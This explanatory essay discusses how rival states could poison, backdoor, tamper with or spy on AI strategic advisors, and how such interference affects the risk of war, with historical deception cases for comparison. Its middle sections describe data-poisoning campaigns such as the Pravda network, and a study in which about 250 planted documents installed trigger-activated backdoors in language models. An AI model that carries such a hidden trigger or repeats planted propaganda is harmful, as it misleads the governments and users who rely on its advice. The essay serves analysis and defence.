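### The Pravda network

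Language models learn from public text in training, and many also search the web before they answer. Data poisoning means planting false or harmful material in the training text or in the web pages they find.

The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites copy Russian state media and friendly influencers and publish nothing original. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a European language model, cites estimates that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently for machines rather than people to read.

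Researchers disagree about how well this works. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network. According to the Russia-focused site Riddle, the chatbots repeated the claims in 34 per cent of answers, debunked them in 48 per cent and declined to answer in the rest. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, object that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions, wrote obscure ones to get around safety filters, and counted some answers as repeating the claims even though those answers had flagged them as false. They put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries, and found a much smaller effect.

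Two audits from 2026 found even larger effects. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026, in Ukrainian) reports that the British think tank Demos tested five models on claims from a sanctioned Russian front organisation. In one answer, a Mistral model confirmed a false story that senior Ukrainian officials were mining cryptocurrency at state power stations. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index deliberately chose subjects that mainstream outlets had barely covered.

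| Audit | Number of answers | Share that backed or repeated the claims |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 450 | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 416 | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | 3,000 | About 17%, and another 31% used the claims without naming their origin |
| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | 256 | About 70%, including claims that were contested rather than false |

(A fifth figure needs care. Desmarais (2025), in *AI chatbots are spewing Russian propaganda, study finds*, reports that almost one in five answers about Ukraine linked to Russian state sources. But a chatbot may cite a source in order to rebut it. Of the 34 answers in which Alyukov and colleagues found links to Pravda sites, only four used them to support a false claim.)

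The audits asked different questions, so the table does not show that chatbots got worse. Much of the variation probably comes from differences in how much reliable coverage was available. Alyukov and colleagues found that links to Pravda sites appeared almost entirely in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. They attribute these links to "data voids", subjects on which a search finds little besides such stories, and see little evidence that Russia has successfully manipulated the models.

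That is reassuring for someone who asks a chatbot about the news, but less so for a government. Strategic questions are often about things that few reliable outlets cover, such as an obscure general or a rumoured split in a foreign cabinet. An attacker who writes the only public pages on such a subject has no other pages to outweigh. A government may have secret sources to check those pages against, but an attacker will try to feed false information to those sources too.

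If an advisor searches the web, its owner can block a bad site as soon as someone identifies it, but removing what a model has already learned is harder. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for propaganda in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web from which many developers take training data. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

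DFRLab also gave an older Meta model, Llama 3.1 405B, the opening sentences of known propaganda articles to see whether it would complete them. The model reproduced, almost word for word, an article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which the web archive Common Crawl had saved at least 17 times in 2023. But it reproduced nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 pages in the archive. The archive had saved mostly empty pages from a Chinese operation, because its software could not read the way those pages were built. The biolab result shows only that the model had memorised the article, and a model can do that without presenting the article's claims as true. Llama's training data ended before most Pravda articles existed, so the test could not measure that network's effect.

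### How few documents it takes

Far fewer documents can be enough if the attacker designs them for the purpose. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents designed to make the models produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

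For the largest model, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The result contradicts the assumption in earlier work that an attacker has to control a fixed share of the data, which would make big models very hard to poison. If 250 documents were also enough for a model with a trillion parameters and proportionally more text, they would make up about one part in 48 million of that text. But nobody has shown this, and the largest model in the study was small by current standards.

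The attack by Souly and colleagues was also very simple, and they did not test whether such a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger) would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. DFRLab and Breaking Defense's *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing* (2026) both describe retraining from scratch as the only cure for a poisoned model. That goes beyond the Souly study, which found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

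When a government adapts a commercial model to its own records, it adds a second stage of training that an attacker could poison. Souly and colleagues poisoned this stage too, teaching models to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. An attacker cannot reach this data through the open web, but developers often buy it from outside contractors, and a spy could join one of those firms.

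### Doctored models, overloaded machines and misled readers

Someone who can alter the model's own file can change its behavior directly, rather than planting text and hoping the model learns the right lesson from it. This usually takes an insider or a break-in, and the owner can catch it by comparing the file's hash with that of a trusted copy. That check doesn't help if the model was already untrustworthy when it arrived. A state that downloads a foreign open-weight model to catch up with its rivals has to trust whoever made it, and ordinary tests may not reveal a backdoor, because the model behaves normally without the trigger. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work which found that backdoors were more likely to survive safety training in large models. TrojAI, an American intelligence research program, is looking for ways to detect backdoors.

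Attacking a rival's computing power is a cruder method. Besides bombing data centers, Chinese writers propose "soft-kill" attacks that fill the battlefield with electromagnetic noise, so that the enemy's computers waste scarce capacity processing it. An article in Small Wars Journal points out that an adversary may only need to exhaust an AI system's resources, not destroy it. A one-minute delay could make an air-defence system useless but would hardly affect an advisor with weeks to consider a question. It would matter more to a cabinet with an hour left to answer an ultimatum.

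The remaining target is the people who read the advice. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Georgetown University's CSET found that the Chinese military had requested "cognitive targeting tools" and technology to generate deepfakes. A forged recording of a foreign leader could outweigh a correct forecast. Even an attacker with no access to a sound advisor could spread a rumour that it was compromised.

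The Chinese army's newspaper also warned in April 2025 that the army's own commanders could become dependent on AI. It recommended adding deception to simulations so that commanders learn when to overrule the AI. The risk of such training is that an officer who expects bad advice may reject good advice, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did.

### Bending advice without being noticed

An attack on a rival's advisor would be more useful if it left the advisor fluent and generally accurate but made it, for example, underestimate the attacker's strength or overestimate the attacker's willingness to fight. If the attack made the advisor produce gibberish, any user would notice that something was wrong.

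The owner would have trouble detecting a moderate bias from outcomes alone. Suppose an attacker has made an advisor's estimates 10 percentage points too low for events that are about as likely as not. By the standards used earlier for comparing advisors, the owner would need to check about 200 forecasts to find the bias, which would take nearly ten years at 20 forecasts a year. If a trigger such as the name of one island set off the bias, checking forecasts about other subjects would not reveal it. Souly and colleagues' poisoned models behaved normally without their triggers, but the researchers did not try to produce a subtle bias in strategic judgment.

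The closest evidence concerns opinions about governments. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched for Chinese state media in a large public collection of Chinese training text. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, shared long passages with articles that the state had scripted or selected. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24 per cent.

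The researchers then further trained an open-weight model, Llama 2 13B, on the scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, almost 80 per cent of its Chinese-language answers to questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's. After 64,000, it answered that China was a democracy, whereas the original model had answered that it was an autocracy. Training on other Chinese text also moved the answers in the government's favour, but less than the scripted articles did.

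Commercial models show a similar pattern. Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English, and had nine people compare the answers without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75 per cent of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time, as they would by chance. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models also tended to describe a government more favourably in its own language when that government controlled the press more tightly.

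This shows that a state can tilt a model's answers without tampering with the model and without most users noticing. Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been unintentional, since governments wrote the articles to persuade people. The tilt is also general rather than a chosen error in a particular forecast, and an owner can look for it by asking the model the same question in two languages. A more favorable description of a government need not change an estimate of whether its army can cross a river. It could matter more for judging intentions, because an advisor that had learned a government's account of itself might overrate the credibility of its assurances.

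There is less public evidence about deployed military systems. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* describes a program, SABER, that is building a team to attack American military AI to find its weaknesses. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the program because researchers had tested such attacks mostly in controlled conditions, which left the risks on a real battlefield "largely unknown". Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (February 2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract. According to DARPA's SABER *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), the test systems are a ground vehicle and a drone with cameras and other sensors, so the team's findings will reveal more about how AI recognises objects than about how it judges an enemy's plans.

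Breaking Defense says it is unclear whether the Pentagon has already encountered poisoned models in its systems, and that most of the defence professionals its writer speaks to don't know such poisoning is possible. In The Cipher Brief's *Counter-AI May Be the Most Important AI Battlefront*, a former CIA official who led the agency's digital transformation writes that attacks on AI often develop faster than the defences.

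For now, an attacker who wants to steer an advisor quietly has more proven ways to do it by manipulating what the advisor observes than by tampering with its training. The commander at Zhurihe chose what Blue's AI would conclude and where Blue would shoot, and no public experiment with poisoned data has steered military advice so precisely.

### Whether AI favours the deceiver

Geist argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may help the side that hides at least as much as the side that seeks. Many strategists instead expect AI to make hiding harder. Lin quotes several in *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025) who fear that cheap sensors and AI analysis will expose even mobile missiles and submarines.

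Lin's review gives two reasons. The first is that an observer can't tell from the data alone which data to trust. The observer needs a prior theory of which reports to discount, and if an enemy understands that theory, more data may only make the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

The second reason is that the computation can take too long. If an observer sees 20 objects and each may be a real launcher or a decoy, there are about a million possible combinations. With 40 objects there are about a trillion. Extra sensors rule out many combinations but also add readings that the computer has to reconcile, and in the worst cases the work grows faster than any realistic supply of computers. A plan to destroy every launcher could then arrive after the launchers have moved, which would make it useless.

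The deceiving state also knows the truth about its own forces. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, point out that it can study those forces thoroughly and use AI to design the most convincing fakes, while its enemy has to learn from scraps of information that may be false. They call such a system a "fog of war machine". It might imitate real units or produce signals so confusing that neither people nor machines could make sense of them.

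Lin admires the book but notes two limits to the argument about computation. It applies to the worst cases, which may be rare on real battlefields, and an approximate answer may be good enough while taking far less work. Geist and Blumenthal reply, in effect, that a clever enemy will look for flaws in the approximations. The argument about untrustworthy data seems more important for a strategic advisor, because forecasting a rival's intentions depends more on deciding whom to believe than on sorting thousands of radar contacts.

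An observer with many independent sources is harder to fool. If a decoy has an 80 per cent chance of fooling any one sensor, it has only a 33 per cent chance of fooling all five sensors, provided that their errors are unrelated. But a good decoy imitates heat, radar and radio signals together, so the sensors' errors are related. Failed deception can be worse for the deceiver than none, because a group of exposed decoys suggests where the deceiver wants the observer to look.

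Comparing models has a similar weakness, since two models that search the same web can agree because they found the same bad page. A second chatbot would have exposed the problem in Alyukov and colleagues' test, where nearly all the links to Pravda sites came from Microsoft's Copilot. But on the thinly covered subjects that the Global Disinformation Index chose, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70 per cent of answers and Mistral Large in 71 per cent. If both models answered the same questions, they must both have repeated such claims on at least 41 per cent of them.

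Provenance records, which show where each piece of data came from, would let an owner exclude doubtful sources and trace a strange answer back to its origin. An article in Breaking Defense recommends that the Pentagon require them for any model it uses in defence or intelligence work. The developer described in *TildeOpen LLM* already removes sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from its training data. But Waight and colleagues found that only 12 per cent of the documents that matched Chinese state media came from known government or news sites. Other sites had copied the rest, so a list of banned addresses would have missed most of the material. The TildeOpen developer therefore also filters Russian-language text by topic. A government advisor still needs some Russian propaganda in its training data, because without any it will be poor at predicting what Moscow will say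 next.

### Whether a stronger advisor is harder to fool

A stronger model should be better at noticing that two reports contradict each other or that a source has a motive to lie. There is some evidence that chatbots have become more consistent, though consistent answers can still be wrong. In a 2024 study cited by Alyukov and colleagues, up to 53 per cent of a chatbot's answers about the war in Ukraine changed when researchers repeated a question. In Alyukov and colleagues' own test, 3 to 17 per cent changed, but that test used different questions.

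Other evidence suggests that larger models are easier to influence. Waight and colleagues found that in 88 per cent of comparisons, Claude Opus's answer about China was more favourable in Chinese, against 69 per cent for the smaller Claude Sonnet. GPT-4o also showed a larger tilt than GPT-3.5. Larger models may learn more from all their training text, including propaganda. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because larger models needed about as many poisoned documents as small ones but train on more text, in which an attacker can hide them.

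A strong advisor also tends to draw on more sources. Suppose each source has a 2 per cent chance of being under an enemy's control. The chance that the enemy controls at least one is about 18 per cent with 10 sources and about 64 per cent with 50. But if the advisor weighs its sources sensibly, one false source among 50 should change its advice much less than one among 10. An advisor with more sources is therefore more likely to take in something false but less likely to depend on it, unless only one of those sources can answer the question.

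A more intelligent advisor can't make up for missing evidence. If a decoy gives exactly the same readings as a real gun, no model can use those readings to tell them apart. A stronger advisor helps only if the deceiver has left some difference to find. The deceiver may not need an equally strong advisor, because a state that plans its decoys with an ordinary open-weight model already knows which of its guns are real.

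## How spying and sabotage against advisors affect the risk of war

The closest precedent for an AI strategic advisor in a dangerous rivalry is RYaN, a Soviet program of the early 1980s named after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Soviet officers fed it false alarms without any enemy interference.

### A computer that scored the balance of power

*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, describes a computer model that the KGB, the Soviet security service, used to assess the strategic balance. The KGB had told the Politburo in the late 1970s that it could no longer do this without a computer. The model went into use in 1979 and drew on 40,000 weighted pieces of military, political and economic data. About 200 employees kept it up to date.

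The model fixed the United States' score at 100 and scored the Soviet Union relative to it. Soviet experts thought their country would be safe from an American first strike at a score of 60, though they preferred 70. Below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. According to a partly censored passage, a pre-emptive attack would follow within weeks of a score below 40, but the board found no evidence that the Politburo had made any such plan.

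The KGB's analysts assumed that the United States might attack once it was far enough ahead. More data could change their score of the American lead without correcting that assumption. An AI advisor whose designers made the same assumption would treat every gain in a rival's strength as a sign of hostile intent.

KGB officers abroad also had to look for signs of an attack. From February 1983 their stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new. Moscow had listed blood drives as a possible preparation for war, so the London station sent a story about a local campaign for blood donors. Moscow praised the report. Most of the London officers doubted that an attack was coming, but they sent what headquarters wanted. Their reports made the leaders more anxious, and the leaders asked for more reports.

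A network like this produces alarms even if each station is fairly careful. If 40 stations each have a 5 per cent chance of noticing an alarming coincidence in any two weeks, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will report something.

### Able Archer

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an annual exercise called Able Archer. That year the exercise used new procedures and simulated moving NATO forces through every stage of alert. The Soviet Union flew more than 36 intelligence missions, stopped ordinary flights for a week and took nuclear weapons to some units by helicopter. An American general, Leonard Perroots, saw signs of the Soviet alert and advised against raising the readiness of American forces.

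The board concluded that Soviet military leaders may have seriously feared a real attack under cover of the exercise. It blamed bad relations, the illness of the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and Soviet war plans based on the assumption that NATO would attack in this way. The National Security Archive, which helped get the report declassified, also regards the scare as real.

Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn’t*, disagrees. Drawing on East European archives and interviews with Soviet officials, he argues that RYaN was still a research project in 1983. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told East German colleagues that the main decisions about it had yet to be taken. The list of 292 warning signs was not final until 1986. The head of East Germany's foreign intelligence called the work a "burdensome waste of time". (The model that scored the balance of power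 could have been running while the system for combining warning signs was unfinished, so the two accounts may partly describe different things.)

Miles also points out that the Politburo's first meeting after the exercise, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic matters. He says the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as NATO's script reached the use of nuclear weapons, which would make no sense if Soviet commanders expected a real strike. The board's account fits this less well, since it says the halt to ordinary flights lasted until 10 November.

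Miles has the better evidence about the Politburo, although the KGB's own archives remain closed and retired officials may play down their fears. Some Soviet units did take unusual precautions, and a mistake then would have been more dangerous. But the Soviet Union does not seem to have come close to ordering an attack.

Spying helped to calm the 1983 war scare. Rainer Rupp, an East German agent at NATO headquarters, reported no sign that the alliance was preparing for war. Soviet officers also listened to the circuits that NATO would have used to release nuclear weapons, and believed they would recognise a real order.

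Under the bargaining model, spying on an AI advisor could bring a similar benefit. In the earlier example of learning in secret, war came only because the proposer could not see the receiver's forecast. A proposer that could read it would offer just enough to avoid war. The receiver would get less on average, so it has good reason to keep spies out even when spying would make peace more likely.

### Feeding a rival false material

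In the Second World War, Britain's security service, MI5, controlled almost every German spy in the country. A committee named after the Roman numeral XX, a double cross, decided what these agents should report. Most of what they reported had to be true, or Germany would have stopped believing them.

The most successful double agent was a Spaniard code-named Garbo, who invented more than twenty sub-agents. A few hours before the Normandy landings in June 1944, his controllers let him warn Germany that the invasion was coming, too late for the warning to help. Three days later he reported that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. Germany kept strong forces there for weeks. Dummy camps and false radio traffic supported the same story, so it is hard to say how much Garbo achieved alone. An AI advisor that counted his sub-agents as independent sources would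 have been especially easy to convince.

MI5 could tell which of its lies Germany believed because it had the rare advantage of reading secret German messages. But someone who tampers with an AI advisor may never see the advice it gives.

The Farewell operation of the 1980s used products as well as reports. Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom French intelligence code-named Farewell, copied about 4,000 documents on the Soviet theft of Western technology. They identified more than 200 Soviet officers and listed the technology the KGB still wanted. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about Vetrov in July 1981, and Western governments later expelled or exposed about 200 officers and their sources.

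In *The Farewell Dossier*, Gus Weiss describes how the United States used the list. He was on Reagan's National Security Council staff and proposed letting the KGB steal products that would seem genuine but later fail. By his account, doctored chips reached Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. He says the Soviets never detected the operation, but as its planner he had a reason to present it as a success.

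The explosion is the best-known part of the story and the least certain. In 2004, a Taipei Times column credited the sabotage with "a huge explosion in Siberia", and a memoir by Thomas Reed, a former White House official, attributed a pipeline explosion to it. Weiss's own 1996 account mentions the turbines but no explosion. A former KGB officer from the region denied the story, and no public Soviet or American record confirms it.

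### Five ways tampering could affect the risk of war

A government that discovers a rival has tampered with its AI advisor may think an attack is coming. How worried it should be depends on how often rivals do this in ordinary times. Suppose the government puts the chance of an attack at 5 per cent, and a rival planning one would tamper with the advisor 90 per cent of the time. If peaceful rivals do so 30 per cent of the time, the discovery should raise the government's estimate to only 14 per cent. If they do so 3 per cent of the time, the estimate should rise to 61 per cent.

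Governments hack each other constantly without going to war, which suggests that most intrusions should cause little alarm when discovered. But the victim may not know what the intruder wanted. Ben Buchanan argued in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that a state may break into a rival's networks for purely defensive reasons, and that the rival will still feel threatened because the same access could serve an attack. An intruder who is only reading an AI advisor's forecasts may also be able to change them. Finding an intruder in a nuclear attack warning system during a crisis would be much more alarming than finding one in a planning office in a quiet year.

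Tampering could also cause war by making leaders distrust good advice. In the first bargaining example, A's leaders put their chance of winning at 0.85 when the true figure was 0.6, which ruled out a deal. If an advisor reports 0.6 and the leaders give that figure half the weight, their estimate falls to 0.725 and they can settle. If they suspect tampering and give it only a tenth of the weight, their estimate falls only to 0.825, which is still too high for a deal.

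Weiss counted on this kind of distrust. He thought the Farewell operation would succeed even if the KGB found out, because the Soviets would then also reject the genuine material they had stolen. In 1985 Mitterrand wrongly came to believe that Vetrov had been an American plant, and dismissed the head of the French service. But distrust could also help keep the peace if the advisor had been urging an attack.

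If the victim suspects nothing, it may act on the bad advice. Whether that leads to war depends on what the attacker wants the victim to believe. A state that wants concessions will make itself look strong, and a victim that believes this will settle for less. A state that plans a surprise attack will make itself look weak or peaceful. But a victim that becomes too optimistic may demand so much that no deal is possible, even if the attacker meant only to make it careless.

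The attacker may also overestimate what it has achieved. Between 1942 and 1944, Britain's sabotage service dropped about fifty agents into the German-occupied Netherlands, where the Germans were waiting for them. Captured radio operators had been sending messages under German control, some without the agreed security checks, yet the service kept believing it was building a resistance network. A state that has tampered with a rival's advisor could be fooled in the same way if the rival has found the intrusion and is sending back false signs of success.

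Suppose that two sides are evenly matched and that each would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. If A believes that its sabotage has raised its chance of winning to 0.75, it will insist on at least 0.65 of the prize. B still thinks the odds are even and will concede no more than 0.6, so they fight, whether or not A is right about the sabotage. A cannot justify its demand by revealing the sabotage, because B would then repair the damage. A may also feel pressure to attack soon, before a routine software update removes its access. But an attacker that knows how fragile its access is should discount the advantage heavily. If A thought its chance of winning was only 0.65, it would demand 0.55, and the two sides could settle.

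Finally, both sides might doubt their advisors and become more cautious. Suppose each advisor reports an even chance of winning, but each government thinks tampering could have raised the figure by 0.15 and plans for the worst. Both then act as if their chance were 0.35, and each would accept as little as a quarter of the prize rather than fight. The range of deals that both prefer to war grows from 0.2 to 0.5 of the prize.

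Miles describes a case where such doubt may have helped. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported a mass launch of American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, and the General Staff immediately accepted his conclusion. Miles takes this as a sign that the Soviets had little trust in their own technology. But planning for the worst favours peace only if the outcome leaders fear most is losing a war they start. If they fear a surprise attack more, planning for the worst gives them a reason to strike first.

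Discovering an intrusion in the middle of a crisis seems to be the most dangerous of these possibilities, because the victim then has a reason to act quickly and little time to find out what the intruder was doing. Leaders losing trust in good advice is probably more common, but it does harm more slowly because they usually have other advisors.

### Guarding an advisor at home

A government also has to protect its AI advisor from insiders, since an employee or contractor may have better access than any foreign hacker. It can require two people to approve each change to the model or its data, and keep the people who choose the data apart from those who test the advice. It can give each office a slightly different version of a false detail and see which version reaches the rival. It can also have a separate team write forecasts without the advisor, and investigate if the advisor's forecasts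 suddenly differ from the team's.

These precautions have drawbacks. In the 1960s James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, became convinced that a Soviet spy had penetrated the agency. His search damaged the careers of loyal officers, and the agency turned away genuine defectors. A government that searched as hard for tampering in its AI advisor might cut the advisor off from the data that made it useful.

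The advisory board's main recommendation in 1990 offers a less demanding precaution. The board criticised American analysts for stating flatly in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not fear a war. It wanted them to set out each plausible explanation, its probability and the harm that would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Suppose an advisor puts the chance that a rival's alert is a bluff at 90 per cent, and the chance that the rival is frightened at 10 per cent. If wrongly dismissing real fear would do a hundred times as much harm as wrongly taking a bluff seriously, policymakers should act on the less likely explanation. An attacker who lowered the estimated probability of real fear from 10 to 5 per cent would not change that decision.

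### When the supplier becomes the suspect

Companies now build the best models, so a government also has to decide whether to trust its supplier. In 2026 the United States treated one of its own leading AI companies as a security threat.

Anthropic's contracts barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded in February that the company accept "all lawful uses", and that it refused. On 3 March he determined that Claude presented a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. The war against Iran had begun less than a week earlier, and American forces were using Claude to help choose targets.

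On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the decision two to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had also argued that the company might withdraw its service because of its "ideological" views. At the time, the administration was looking for a way to use Anthropic's Mythos model.

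In August a federal court in California had reached the opposite conclusion about a parallel designation, finding it unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected that the military cannot plan properly if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. CCIA, a technology industry group, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the later appeals ruling leaves contractors unsure what counts as a risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

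Anthropic had openly stated the limits in dispute, which is very different from secret sabotage. But any company that trains a model shapes how it answers, and a government may be unable to tell a safety rule from a hidden preference. If the government ran a fixed copy on its own machines, the company could not change the model or switch it off. That would not remove anything the company had already trained into the model, and the copy would soon be out of date. The Pentagon's policy of adopting new models within 30 days requires it to trust suppliers again each time.

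Excluding a supplier can also widen or reverse an advisor gap. If the excluded company has the best model, the government accepts worse advice for the sake of security. A rival could try to provoke the exclusion by spreading doubts about the company, which would be easier than corrupting its model.

### Agreements not to interfere

Rivals have sometimes agreed to leave certain systems alone. In their 1972 arms-control agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with the satellites each used to check the other's compliance. A 1971 agreement requires each to tell the other at once if it detects signs of interference with its missile-warning systems. These agreements helped both countries, because each was safer when the other could see that no attack was coming.

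Two rivals could make a similar promise about AI advisors. They could agree not to change data or models in each other's systems that warn of nuclear attack or advise on nuclear weapons, without prohibiting reading them. A ban on all spying would be unrealistic, and it would also stop the kind of spying that calmed the Soviet Union in 1983. But even under the narrower agreement, a victim often could not tell whether an intruder had come to read the data and models or to change them.

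Sabotage of an AI advisor is harder to detect than sabotage of a satellite. The owner of a blinded satellite usually knows at once, but an advisor with a moderate bias could keep giving plausible answers for years. AI advisors also make mistakes that nobody planted, so a government could accuse its rival of sabotage because of an ordinary fault. The victim is more likely to discover sabotage from traces of a break-in or from a defector than from the advice itself.

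Even uncertain detection can deter a state from breaking an agreement not to tamper with a rival's AI advisor. If tampering brings a gain of 1 and exposure brings a loss of 5, a state will refrain as long as it expects to be caught more than a fifth of the time. In a crisis, though, the gain may be much larger, and if it rises to 10, even certain discovery will not deter tampering. The agreement is therefore more likely to hold in quiet times than in a crisis, when it is needed more.

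In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to hack businesses to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but by 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken the agreement. A similar agreement on military advisors would probably be harder to monitor, because security companies could count break-ins across many businesses, but few outsiders will ever be allowed to inspect a secret advisor.

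The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 could let one government ask the other about a suspicious intrusion. Guilty and innocent governments would both deny involvement, so a denial alone would be weak evidence. The exchange might still be useful if it gave both sides a reason to wait while they investigated.

A government can restrain itself in some ways without an agreement with its rival. In 1983 Reagan and other senior American officials stayed out of Able Archer, a NATO nuclear exercise, so that it would not look like preparation for a real attack. A government could also keep its hackers out of a rival's nuclear-warning systems during a crisis. It would lose some information, but it would avoid being discovered there when its rival was most likely to mistake an intrusion for the start of an attack.
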